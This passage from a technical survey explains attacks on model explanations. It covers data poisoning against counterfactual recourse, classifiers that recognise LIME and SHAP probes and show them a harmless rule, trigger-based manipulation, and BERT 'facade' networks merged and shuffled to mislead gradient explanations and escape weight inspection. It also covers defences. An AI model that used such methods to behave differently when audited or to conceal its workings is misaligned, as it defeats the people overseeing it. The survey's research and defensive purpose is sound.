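3. Compute several different counterfactuals for it.
4. Place a new example on the line from the original through each counterfactual, either at the counterfactual or a little beyond it.
5. Label the new examples "refused", add them to the training data and return to step 2 until there is enough poison.

The effect is easiest to follow in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the training data contain a refused applicant at 2 on some scale and an approved one at 4. The boundary lies halfway between them at 3, so the refused applicant has to move by 1. Adding a false refusal at 3 shifts the boundary to 3.5 and increases the required move to 1.5. Placing the false refusal at 3.2, slightly past the old boundary, increases the required move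 to 1.6.

The researchers proved that with this classifier, the procedure makes recourse harder for any single refused person in the training data. They did not prove this for other models, but they suggest that a nearest-neighbour classifier can stand in for more sophisticated ones.

Real applicants usually have more than one route to approval. The applicant in the earlier loan example could raise income by 0.5 or cut debt by 1, so poisoned data that blocked only the first route would increase the smallest change needed for approval to 1 at most. Using several counterfactuals in step 3 lets the attacker block several routes at once.

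A search that reports a required change of 1.5 after this attack is correct, because the poisoned model rejects everyone between 3 and 3.5. In the jointly trained networks of Slack and colleagues, however, the search missed smaller changes that would have worked. Poisoning is mainly an attack on the model, and an accurate counterfactual explanation reflects the damage, so the applicant is advised to make a larger change.

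### How much poison the attack needed

The researchers tested the attack on three small data sets. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants with seven numerical features each, Diabetes has 442 patients with nine, and Communities and Crime has 1,994 places with 100. They trained a linear classifier, a random forest and a neural network on each data set.

They then applied four counterfactual methods. Slack and colleagues also attacked two of these, DiCE and Prototypes. The third returns the nearest training example with the desired label, and the fourth, FACE, looks for counterfactuals that resemble real data. The attacker always built the poison with DiCE, whichever method the victim used. The researchers ran each test five times, holding back a different fifth of the data each time, and varied the amount of poison from 5% to 70%.

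The table gives the median increase in the cost of recourse when the attack targeted everyone. Cost is the sum of the absolute changes to all features.

| Model and data | Nearest example, 10% poison | DiCE, 10% | Prototypes, 20% | FACE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, German Credit | +1.06 | +1.93 | +0.38 | +2.36 |
| Neural network, Diabetes | +0.68 | +0.66 | +1.24 | +1.60 |
| Neural network, Crime | +5.18 | +6.65 | +9.04 | +11.81 |
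| Linear classifier, German Credit | +4.94 | +7.59 | +8.33 | −0.91 |
| Linear classifier, Diabetes | +2.28 | +2.23 | +2.46 | −0.03 |
| Linear classifier, Crime | +9.81 | +9.45 | +14.22 | +15.24 |

Costs rose in 33 of the 36 combinations of data, model and method. All three failures involved FACE, two with the linear classifier and one with a random forest. The researchers think FACE may require a different strategy. They also suggest that favouring plausible counterfactuals makes a method more stable, since FACE and Prototypes both needed more poisoned data than the other two methods.

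The increases are hard to compare across data sets because the number of features differs. An increase of 6.65 on Crime averages 0.07 per feature across 100 features, while 1.93 on German Credit averages 0.28 across seven. The increases are also hard to compare across methods, because the researchers set each method's poisoning percentage at the amount where the increase became significant. For example, the 11.81 for FACE came from four times as much poison as the 6.65 for DiCE.

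Widening the gap between groups was harder. To do this, the attacker poisoned only examples from one group, which requires knowing each person's sex or race. With DiCE and the neural network, 40% poison widened the gap in costs by 10.09 on Crime but by only 0.47 on German Credit. The researchers attribute this to the groups' features overlapping so much that poison aimed at one group also affects the other.

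Accuracy fell as the share of poisoned training data rose, and it fell most when the attack targeted everyone. A lender that tests its model on clean data could notice the drop, which makes the attack harder to hide.

Looking for the false examples directly worked badly. The researchers tried two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor. A fair share of the examples the detectors flagged were poison, but they missed so much of it that flagging examples at random, at the true rate of poisoning, would have caught more. This is not surprising, because the procedure places each false example close to a real one. These detectors also normally ignore labels, and a false refusal is suspicious because of its label. Checking labels against repayment records might work better, but the researchers left new defences to future work.

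Poisoning 10% to 40% of the training data would be hard if the target is a bank that trains on its own loan book. On German Credit, each training run used 800 real applicants, so 10% means at least 80 invented applicants and 40% at least 320. An attacker would have to break into the bank's records, or take out dozens of loans and default on them. The attack is more plausible where an organisation buys data or collects it from sources it does not control. One of the researchers' examples is a system that detects events in water distribution networks.

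An attack on one person should need far fewer examples, and a single one was enough in the nearest-neighbour case above. The researchers tested this version only with the neural network on Diabetes, because they had to repeat the whole attack for every patient.

### Small changes that reverse the advice

A small change to an applicant's record can reverse the advice that applicant gets, so an attacker who can alter the record doesn't need access to the training set. This can happen even with an exact search, which can give nearly identical people opposite advice, as in the earlier example of people at 4.9 and 5.1.

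Suppose a model approves loans with a standardised length of at most −1 or at least 1.1. Changing the loan length in an applicant's record from 0.04 to 0.06 switches the counterfactual advice from "take a shorter loan" to "take a longer loan". The recommended change in length is 1.04 in both cases.

How much this hurts the applicant depends on how the advice is worded. Suppose the true value is 0.04 but the record shows 0.06. Advice to reach 1.1 still works, though it requires an increase of 1.06, which is 0.02 more than the best option. If the advice is to add 1.04, the applicant only reaches 1.08 and the model rejects the application again.

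### Why the cheapest advice is the most fragile

The second kind of failure can occur with only one route to approval and no attacker. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) describes a bank that promises a loan to a customer who increases their savings by a set amount. By the time the customer has done so, their working hours have fallen slightly, and the model still predicts a default. The bank must then either grant a loan that may bankrupt the customer or break its promise after the customer has saved the money.

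They proved that the recourse requiring the least effort always has this weakness, assuming, as most work on recourse does, that larger changes take strictly more effort and that anyone who can make a change can also make part of it. If this counterfactual lay inside the approved region, the applicant could stop a little earlier and still gain approval with less effort. It must therefore lie on the boundary, where an arbitrarily small change in the wrong direction leads to a refusal. In the loan example, raising income from 3 to 3.5 brings the total to exactly 5. If the applicant's debt has also risen from 2 to 2.01, the total is only 4.99 and the loan is refused.

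In experiments on five data sets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a person's features that would make the advice fail. Changes of 0.000001 to 0.01 standard deviations were enough. Age in the Adult data has a standard deviation of 13.6 years, so this range corresponds to about seven minutes to seven weeks of age.

Advice for linear models was more brittle than advice for neural networks, because the search can find the exact minimum for a linear model. This complicates the case for exact search as a defence, because finding the nearest counterfactual stops a lender from hiding advice that asks for smaller changes but leaves applicants no margin for error. An auditor can use the exact minimum to compare groups without requiring the lender to recommend it to anyone.

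Because the worst case may be rare in practice, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, drew changes at random from ranges they considered realistic for each feature in five data sets. The advice still often failed. Some people needed much more effort than the original advice required, and others had no permitted change left.

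One of their examples is a patient at high risk of heart disease. Treating a vitamin deficiency is the smallest change that moves the patient into the low-risk region, but normal variation in the body could move the patient back. Virgolin and Fracaros ask that, if the advice fails, some further treatment remain possible and require only a small additional change. They do not require the advice to withstand every such variation.

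### What a safety margin costs

For a linear model, the remedy is exact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that advice survives every change up to size ε if it meets a stricter approval threshold. When features do not influence one another and size means Euclidean distance, the new threshold is

b + ε‖w‖

where b is the old threshold and ‖w‖ is the length of the model's list of weights. In the loan example the weights are 2 for income and −1 for debt, so ‖w‖ = √5, or about 2.24. Protection against changes of up to 0.1 raises the threshold from 5 to about 5.22. The applicant now has to raise income by 0.61 instead of 0.5, which is 22% more.

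Neural networks have no single threshold to raise, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues search for the nearby version of the person for whom the advice works worst, adjust the advice to suit that version, and repeat until the worst version they can find gains approval. The search follows gradients, so it can stop at a local optimum and miss a worse version, which means the method has no guarantee. In the tests, it worked for changes of up to 0.01 standard deviations, but some of the advice failed at 0.1 and 0.5.

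There may also be no robust advice for anyone, even if everyone has ordinary recourse. This can happen if every approved point has a refused point close by. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also changed how the model learns, so that its output is closer to a straight line near real people and depends less on features they cannot change. This increased the percentage of people for whom they found robust advice by up to 100%. Accuracy fell on only two of the five data sets, by up to 3%. The lender then bears part of the burden of robustness, which would otherwise fall entirely on applicants.

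Most counterfactuals change a few features and leave the rest alone. Virgolin and Fracaros found it easier and more reliable to protect the features that change than the ones that stay the same. If a patient has to lower their blood pressure by 10 points and it might drift up by 3, a doctor can aim for a reduction of 13. A doctor can't add a similar margin for a feature that the advice leaves alone. Virgolin and Fracaros suggest considering this when choosing between counterfactuals, since one may depend on keeping a volatile feature steady.

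### Advice that fails after retraining

Lenders also retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following advice may then be judged by a different model. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested two very small changes to training. They either removed one randomly chosen training example or kept the data and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. For each change, they trained 100 new networks on each of six data sets, then counted how often the new networks rejected counterfactuals that the original had approved.

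The worst result, on a data set about seizures, was 94% for both kinds of retraining. The table below shows some of the other results and the effect of a remedy called Stable Neighbor Search. The first figure in each pair is for removing one example and the second is for changing the seed. Costs are Euclidean distances.

| Data and original search | Advice that failed | Failed with the remedy | Average cost before and after |
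|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, gradient search within a growing radius | 94%, 94% | 4%, 16% | 1.36, 3.60 |
| German Credit, smallest Euclidean distance | 36%, 56% | 0%, 6% | 4.49, 6.23 |
| Taiwanese Credit, smallest Manhattan distance | 30%, 78% | 0%, 4% | 1.56, 3.50 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit), smallest Euclidean distance | 55%, 61% | 0%, 0% | 0.11, 1.71 |
| Warfarin dosing, gradient search within a growing radius | 10%, 12% | 1%, 2% | 0.31, 0.50 |

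No attacker was involved here, but a lender that wanted to withdraw its advice could retrain with a new seed and call it routine maintenance. A simple protection is to keep using the old model for people already following its advice, though this risks approving loans that the new model predicts will fail.

Earlier work had recommended placing counterfactuals further past the decision boundary, which helps with linear models because they have only one. A neural network can have many. If it approves values between 1.1 and 1.5, an applicant who moves from 1.1 to 1.45 gets further from one boundary but closer to another. Black and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between how far a counterfactual moved the input and how often it failed. Distance explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on HELOC and 6% or less on the other data sets.

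Their remedy starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t x′) dt

where σ is the network's probability of the desired outcome. This is the average output along a straight line from an all-zero input to x′, the same path that integrated gradients follows with a zero baseline. A high average requires the network to be confident well before the line reaches x′, so that the output does not depend on a sudden rise at the end. In practice the software averages ten points.

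The theory supports this remedy less strongly than the experiments do. Black and colleagues proved a limit on how far the network's average gradients can change when someone retrains only its last layer, and the limit is tighter where the output changes slowly. They acknowledge that this does not directly limit how often advice fails. The remedy also made the changes that the advice calls for about 39% larger on German Credit and more than 15 times as large on HELOC.

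An older method, which looks for counterfactuals among inputs that resemble the training data, also failed less often than most. On German Credit its failure rates were 20% and 35%, but its cost was 7.15, higher than that of Stable Neighbor Search. Its cost was lower only on HELOC, at 1.35.

### Training the model to give better advice

These searches all leave the model unchanged. *Counterfactual Training*, published in January 2026, instead builds the search into training. As the network trains, the software searches for counterfactuals to some of the training examples and uses the results in two ways. It compares finished counterfactuals with real examples that have the desired label, and penalises the network for responding differently to the two. It also takes barely changed inputs from early in each search and trains the network to give them the original label.

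The second use relies on the close relationship between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Training* cites a 2022 result by Pawelczyk and colleagues that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. If a tiny, meaningless change can get an approval, a search for the smallest change will tend to find it. Training the network to ignore such changes means the search no longer suggests them as advice.

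The experiments compared this training with ordinary training on nine data sets: four synthetic sets, four real tables and one set of digit images. The paper's introduction reports that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, but that figure comes from a synthetic set of concentric circles. Measured by average distance to real examples with the desired label, implausibility fell by about 10% on three of the real tables and did not change significantly on the fourth, Adult. By a second measure, which compares whole distributions, it fell by 25% to 63% on the four tables.

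The network also became much harder to fool with adversarial examples, and its accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed except on one credit data set. These tests measured predictions on altered inputs, not whether the advice a person receives would still work if their circumstances changed or the model were retrained.

The training method had a mixed effect on the cost of recourse. When the search could not change age, the cost fell by 66% on one credit data set and 44% on California housing data, but rose by 18% on another credit data set. The share of searches that reached the desired outcome also fell on some data sets, from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on the credit data set where the cost rose. The researchers reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals, and that some of the lost advice had a low cost only because it was implausible. The method also makes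 training take longer, and its results depend heavily on which counterfactual search it uses and how the developer sets it up.

Counterfactual training also uses the labels in its data without checking them, so a false refusal would train the network in the same way as a real one.

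## Models built to mislead LIME

A lender that owns its model can deceive LIME without poisoning data or training a network in an unusual way. To explain the model's output for a row in a table, LIME runs the model on altered copies of that row, which rarely look like data from real people. If software can tell the copies from real data, the lender can apply a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to the copies. Slack and colleagues built such classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, and later researchers have used them to test defences for LIME.

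### One rule for people and another for LIME

The combined classifier e has two cases:

- e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data
- e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased rule that the owner wants to use, and ψ is a harmless rule that ignores race or gender. A detector determines which rule applies.

LIME's altered records are easy to detect in tabular data because of how LIME creates them. It scales the features to a standard deviation of 1 and adds random noise with the same standard deviation to each one separately, rather than deleting words as it does with text. A copy of a defendant with two previous convictions might have 3.4 convictions, or a negative number. The changes also add up across features, so with 100 features a typical copy lies about 10 standard deviations from the original. When Slack and colleagues compressed real and altered records into two dimensions for a plot,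 the two groups were still visibly different.

The owner trains the detector in three steps:

1. Take a sample of real inputs and label them "real".
2. Add LIME's kind of noise to each one and label the results "altered".
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two labels apart.

Slack and colleagues used a random forest with 100 trees. The model's owner has to know how LIME makes its copies, but does not need to know which people the auditor will ask about.

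If the detector works, almost all the outputs LIME collects come from ψ. The explanation may then describe the harmless rule quite accurately, even though the model never uses that rule on real cases.

### Results on three data sets

Slack and colleagues used extreme rules so that there was no doubt about what an accurate explanation should show. COMPAS is software that some US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the COMPAS data set covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule for this data set labelled African American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The rule for Communities and Crime used only the racial make-up of each place, and the rule for German Credit used only gender.

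The harmless rule for COMPAS and Communities and Crime used a column of random values that Slack and colleagues had added to the data. For German Credit, it used loan payments as a share of income. The table gives results for the 10% of each data set held back for testing. The table also includes SHAP for comparison, with a detector trained on SHAP's copies.

| Data | LIME's top feature became the harmless one | Decisions that matched the biased rule | SHAP's top feature was no longer race or gender | Decisions that matched the biased rule |
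|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 under the biased rule and 0 under the combined classifier, while the random column's weight rose from 0 to 0.42. When the harmless rule combined two random columns, they were the top two features in nearly every explanation, and race ranked third about as often as any other feature.

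The attack on LIME therefore meets the stricter of the two conditions an auditor might set, which is that the predictions be identical. The networks trained to hide unequal recourse were not shown to meet this condition.

The random columns make two of the tests less realistic, since an auditor who learned that random values decided people's risk scores would question the model. The German Credit test is better because a lender could plausibly base a decision on payments relative to income.

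The attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed LIME's distance measure, and when they varied the width σ of its distance weights from 0.2 to about 1.25 times the default. This is what one would expect if the model applies the harmless rule to nearly every copy. For the same reason, drawing more copies would reduce LIME's random variation but would not stop the deception.

### How good the detector has to be

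The F1 score combines the share of flagged inputs that are copies with the share of copies that the detector flags. A detector that flags 80 of 100 copies, along with 20 real inputs, scores 0.8. On COMPAS, LIME ranked race first when the detector was poor, but became very vulnerable once the F1 score passed about 0.8.

A rough calculation shows why the change is abrupt. For a fixed set of features, each of LIME's coefficients is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. If the detector missed a random 20% of the copies, race would keep about 20% of its full weight and the harmless feature would get about 80% of its full weight, or 0.08 against 0.34 in the example above. Race would return to first place only if the detector missed more than half of the copies. But real misses are unlikely to be random. The copies closest to the original are probably the hardest to detect, and they count most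 in LIME's fit, so the owner needs a better detector than this calculation suggests.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results. They found that the attack on LIME became sharply more effective above an F1 score of about 0.75.

SHAP alters an input by replacing some of its values with typical values from the data, which makes the altered copies harder to detect. The attack began to affect SHAP with a weaker detector, at an F1 score of about 0.45, but it needed a very accurate one to hide the bias completely. Hiding from SHAP also changed more of the biased rule's decisions on real inputs, including a quarter of them on Communities and Crime. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor could catch them by running both methods, unless the owner had prepared for both.

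### Trained models and a less visible attack

A rule that uses only race is unlike most models in use. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, repeated the attack with trained models on four cybersecurity data sets (phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops). The biased model used every feature, while the harmless one was trained without a chosen "protected" feature, such as whether a website uses encryption. They tried logistic regression, a tree ensemble and two neural networks, and report that the attack worked in every combination, with accuracy close to the original model's. With a neural network on the online-shop data, LIME always ranked the protected feature third for the original model, but the feature dropped out of the top five for the combined classifier.

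An auditor who could read the owner's code would find a detector and two separate models. Makrut, the attack in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), avoids this by changing the parameters of a single network. It exploits the difference between the probability a network outputs and the decision based on it.

Suppose a bank approves applicants when its network outputs a probability above 0.5, and the network gives one applicant 0.9 with a permanent job and 0.6 without one. LIME would give the job a weight of about 0.3. If retraining moves both outputs to 0.75, the weight falls to zero and both decisions stay the same. Hegde and colleagues exploited the fact that probabilities can change without changing decisions. They made explanations uninformative, hid the features that mattered, and produced a chosen explanation whenever an input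 contained a trigger pattern. Checking that the answers come from the deployed model does not help, because they altered that model itself.

Mia and Pritom also tested Makrut. On the intrusion data, it cut the protected feature's average weight from 0.35 to 0.14 and moved the feature from first place to third. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.77, which an auditor might notice, but it hardly changed on the other data sets.

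### Whether the attack carries over to text

All of these tests of the two-rule classifier used tabular data, and Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists the original attack under that category. The attack on LIME in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) targets text, but it changes the input, not the model.

LIME's copies of a text are also often easy to recognise, because LIME deletes words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". As with tables, an owner could train a detector to distinguish real reviews from those with missing words.

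Some copies lose only a word or two, which can make them hard to detect. For a review of 20 different words and a width σ of 0.25, LIME's formula for text gives a copy missing one word a weight of 0.99 and a copy missing ten a weight of 0.25. A review that has lost only the word "very" may still read naturally, so the detector would be weakest on the copies that LIME weights most heavily. Real customers also write fragments such as "great film", and if the detector flagged these, the model would apply the harmless rule to real people. The attack looks feasible for text, but the near-perfect results on tables are a poor guide to how well it would work.

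### Making the copies more realistic

One defence against attacks that recognise LIME's copies is to make the copies look real. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) does this with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The first generates records, and the second learns to tell them from real ones. To explain a decision about one person, the first network generates records with that person's categories, such as sex or type of offence, and the second discards any that look unrealistic.

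In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) compare the attack to the scandal over cars whose software recognised emissions tests. They tried three data generators, and the one using random decision trees worked best. It sets feature values as it follows a path down a tree, then fills in the rest from the real data at the end of the path. With LIME, this generator draws records from the whole population, and LIME's distance weights favour those near the person in question.

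Both studies also tested the case where the owner had the auditor's generator and trained the detector on its output. The table shows how often LIME ranked the sensitive feature first, for the filtered version of the adversarial network and the attack with one harmless feature.

| Data | Ordinary LIME | Adversarial network | Same, owner has the generator | Decision trees | Same, owner has the generator |
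|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |

The decision trees worked well as a defence on the two smaller datasets, even when the model's owner had prepared for them. On Communities and Crime, explanations made with either defence did not rank race first very often. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute this to the links between the dataset's 100 features. For example, the shares of different racial groups in a town must add up to 1. A generator that misses such a rule produces impossible towns, which a detector can learn to recognise.

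An auditor who read further down the list of features would have found race more often. Saito and colleagues found race among the top ten of the 100 features in 84% of the defended explanations on Communities and Crime, and in 83% when the model's owner had the generator. With ordinary LIME, the figure was 9%, about what chance would give.

More realistic copies also reduce the share of real people who get the biased rule, because the detector mistakes more of them for copies and they get the harmless rule instead. In one test on COMPAS, the owner could apply the biased rule to only 54% of real defendants when the detector was trained on output from the decision trees, compared with 98% when it was trained on LIME's usual noise. The owner could raise the 54% to 85% by lowering the detector's threshold, but more copies would then get the biased answer too.

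Keeping the generator secret matters more for some generators than others. With another of the three, which draws records from bell curves fitted to the data, LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in every COMPAS and German Credit case against the usual attack, but in none when the owner had the same generator. An owner who guesses the wrong generator can also fail. When the detector had learned to recognise copies from the third generator, a type of neural network, ordinary LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in at least 98% of cases on all three data sets. An owner might train one detector on several generators at once, but neither study tried this.

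The defence also changes LIME's explanations of models that were not built to mislead it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared LIME with and without the decision trees on four ordinary models trained on COMPAS. The average difference per feature was 0.08 to 0.12, which is considerable when a feature that alone determines the model's output has a weight of 0.42. The comparison does not show which explanations are more accurate. The auditor also needs realistic data to train a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to the training data of sensitive models.

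For text, Mihaila and colleagues keep some words fixed and have a language model replace the others, instead of deleting them as LIME does, so every copy is a fluent sentence. Half of the replacements should preserve the predicted label and half should reverse it. They compared the resulting scores with words that people had marked as important. On 50 film-review sentences, a marked word outscored an unmarked one 68% of the time, compared with about 51% for ordinary LIME and 50% for guessing. This measures agreement with people, and Mihaila and colleagues did not test the method against a model built to deceive it. A model's owner could try to train a detector on the language model's replacements, which may have a recognisable style.

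### Comparing the copies with real neighbours

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, keep LIME's usual copies and look for signs that the model treats them differently. The auditor first collects the model's decisions on a set of realistic records. For each new query, the software finds the 15 nearest records and computes

score = d(other) / (d(other) + d(same))

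where d(same) is the largest distance to a neighbour with the same decision as the query, and d(other) is the largest distance to a neighbour with a different decision. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75. If no neighbour got the same decision, the score is 0. A low score therefore means that the model's answer does not fit its decisions about similar people.

The test compares the scores of real records with those of LIME's copies. The result is roughly the difference between the two averages, and a large difference suggests two rules. These are the results for LIME:

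| Data | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A single threshold classifies all of these cases correctly only if it lies between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the variation between runs (0.01 to 0.02). The differences are clearer within COMPAS and within German Credit, but an auditor usually has no honest version of the same model to compare against. The test works poorly for LIME partly because LIME's copies lie so far from real data that their nearest neighbours are a poor guide even when the model has only one rule. It worked better for SHAP, whose copies are more realistic.

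The same scores can repair an explanation. The software discards copies with low scores and draws new ones until it has enough. A copy is more likely to survive if the harmless rule gives the same answer as the biased one, so the surviving answers look more like those of the biased rule. In most of the tests, this made race or gender prominent in the explanation again. On Communities and Crime with one random column, LIME ranked race second more often after the repair, but not first.

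Carmichael and Scheirer also describe an attack that better sampling alone would not stop. An owner could notice many consecutive queries about nearly identical people and answer all of them with the harmless rule. To counter this, they suggest mixing queries about different people. The test needs only a small share of LIME's copies, so the auditor can also send fewer queries and space them out. An owner who keeps a log could still search it for clusters of similar records, although this is harder than spotting an unbroken run.

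They did not test an owner who uses the attack only occasionally. If a lender discriminated against a tenth of its applicants and misled LIME only about them, the result for German Credit would rise from 0.07 to only about 0.08, well below the threshold, because the test relies on averages. The owner could also choose a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased one, such as one based on a feature closely related to race. Fewer copies would then get suspicious answers, though an auditor might recognise the substitute.

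### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score and call the result SHLIME. They hoped it would resist weak detectors, as LIME does, and lose accuracy gradually against strong ones, as SHAP does. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 80% until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more slowly than LIME's.

If an attack reduces LIME's score for race to exactly 0, as in the COMPAS example, multiplying it by SHAP's score gives 0, whatever SHAP's score is. Taking the larger of the two scores, after putting them on a common scale, would preserve a warning from either method. Multiplication also loses the direction of an effect, because two negative scores give a positive product.

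The tests used detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built for SHLIME. But a model's owner may not need a separate detector for each method. Mia and Pritom used one detector for the altered copies of inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, and their classifiers misled both methods with little loss of accuracy.

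## Language models altered to mislead integrated gradients

Integrated gradients depends on how steeply a model's output changes along a path, so an owner must change the model's slopes to mislead it. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, tried this on language models by adding a second network, called a facade, that has steep slopes for words of the owner's choice but hardly affects the predictions. Plain gradients then pointed to unimportant words on most tasks, but integrated gradients mostly did not unless the owner also retrained the original model.

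### Adding a network with misleading slopes

For each possible label, the merged model's output is

F(x) = f(x) + g(x)

where f is the real model and g is the facade. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so each word's gradient in the merged model is its gradient in f plus its gradient in g. The owner wants f to determine the size of the output and g to determine its slope.

A function can have a steep slope even if its output is always small. Suppose a review has two words, each with an embedding of a single number, u for the first and v for the second, and both numbers are 1. The real model is f = 3u, which does not depend on the second word. The facade is g = 0.01 sin(200πv). Its output never exceeds 0.01, but its slope at v = 1 is 2π, or about 6.28. The merged model, f + g, still outputs 3. If each word's score is its gradient times its embedding, the first word gets 3 and the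 second gets 6.28, so 68% of the total goes to a word that has no effect on the real model's output.

Wang and colleagues score words in this way, using absolute values and dividing by the total so that the scores are shares. They train the facade to minimise

−1000 · Σ aⱼ − H(g)

where aⱼ is the share that target word j receives and H(g) is the entropy of the facade's predictions. Entropy is highest when every label is equally likely, and adding the same amount to every label's output doesn't change which label wins. The training is slower than usual because the software has to calculate how the gradients themselves change.

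They built one facade that targets the first word of a text and another that targets stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". On its own, the first-word facade correctly labelled 48.5% of film reviews (two possible labels) and 32.9% of sentence pairs (three possible labels), about as good as guessing. Training a facade does not involve the real model, so an owner can attach a finished facade to a model for a different task.

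### Merging the two sets of weights

Two networks running side by side would be obvious to anyone reading the code, so Wang and colleagues merge them layer by layer. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. The merged layer uses the matrix

| | Inputs from the real model | Inputs from the facade |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs to the real model** | W_f | 0 |
| **Outputs to the facade** | 0 | W_g |

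The zeros keep the networks from affecting each other until the last step, which adds their outputs. The real models were versions of BERT-base, a language model that represents each token with 768 numbers. The facade uses 256 numbers per token, so the merged model uses 1,024, the same as BERT-large.

The owner can hide the two blocks by shuffling the rows and columns and replacing the zeros with small random numbers. This did not affect the results in preliminary tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that inspecting the weights would be a poor way to detect the attack, but they did not study concealment in depth or try to detect a hidden facade.

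Their conclusion may be too pessimistic about the auditor's chances. Shuffling changes the order of the units but not which ones are connected. An auditor could ignore very small weights, trace the remaining connections and look for two groups of units that never exchange information. Larger random numbers would make the groups harder to find, but would also let the facade interfere with the predictions.

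The code may also reveal the facade. BERT repeatedly rescales each token's numbers using their mean and spread, a step called layer normalisation. The merged model has to do this separately for the real model's numbers and the facade's. Wang and colleagues report that they can run the merged model with ordinary BERT-large code, but ordinary layer normalisation treats all the numbers as one group. If the code normalises the facade's numbers separately, it also shows which units belong to the facade.

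### How far the explanations moved

Wang and colleagues tested four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician. Accuracy on reviews was 92.7% before the merge and 92.8% or 92.2% after it, depending on the facade. On sentence pairs, it was 90.7% before and 90.5% or 90.4% after. On biographies, each merged model made one more mistake in 313 cases than the original. The merged and original models agreed on 99% of reviews and 98% of sentence pairs, so the attack nearly meets the stricter condition of identical predictions.

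The table shows how often a target word received the highest score before and after the merge. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added to the embeddings.

| Task and target | Plain gradients | Smoothed gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, first word | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Reviews, stop words | 13.9% → 97.2% | 12.5% → 95.5% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
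| Sentence pairs, first word | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Sentence pairs, stop words | 5.1% → 79.2% | 4.9% → 72.1% | 4.0% → 3.9% |
| Questions, first word | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Questions, stop words | 12.1% → 40.8% | 12.8% → 40.3% | 7.9% → 13.6% |
| Biographies, first word | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Biographies, stop words | 2.9% → 87.9% | 1.9% → 78.9% | 2.9% → 6.7% |

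The attack was weakest on question answering. The stop-word facade also reduced accuracy the most there, cutting the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

Smoothing helped very little, although it would help a lot in the two-word example, where the ripple changes direction so quickly that even slight noise would average its slope to almost nothing. The slopes of the trained facades must therefore keep their direction over longer distances than the noise covers.

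For the biography task, Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the model would learn to rely on gender. They then attached the stop-word facade they had trained on film reviews. With plain gradients, the facade lowered the average score of gendered pronouns from 15% above that of other words to 56% below it. With integrated gradients, the score rose from 43% above to 54% above, so an auditor using that method would still have had reason to suspect bias.

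### Why integrated gradients held up better

Completeness limits what a facade can do because it fixes the sum of the scores. The integrated gradients of f + g are those of f plus those of the facade g, and the facade's scores must add up to g(x) − g(b), where x is the text and b is the baseline. If the facade's output is almost the same for the text and the baseline, its scores add up to almost 0. In the two-word example with a baseline of zeros, the ripple is 0 at both ends of the path, so the second word gets a score of 0 and the first gets 3.

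Wang and colleagues give the related reason that integrated gradients assigns the same scores to any two models that agree on every input, and that the merged and original models nearly agree. Their experiments use gradients of the loss instead of the output, so the scores do not split exactly into two parts, but completeness still determines their total.

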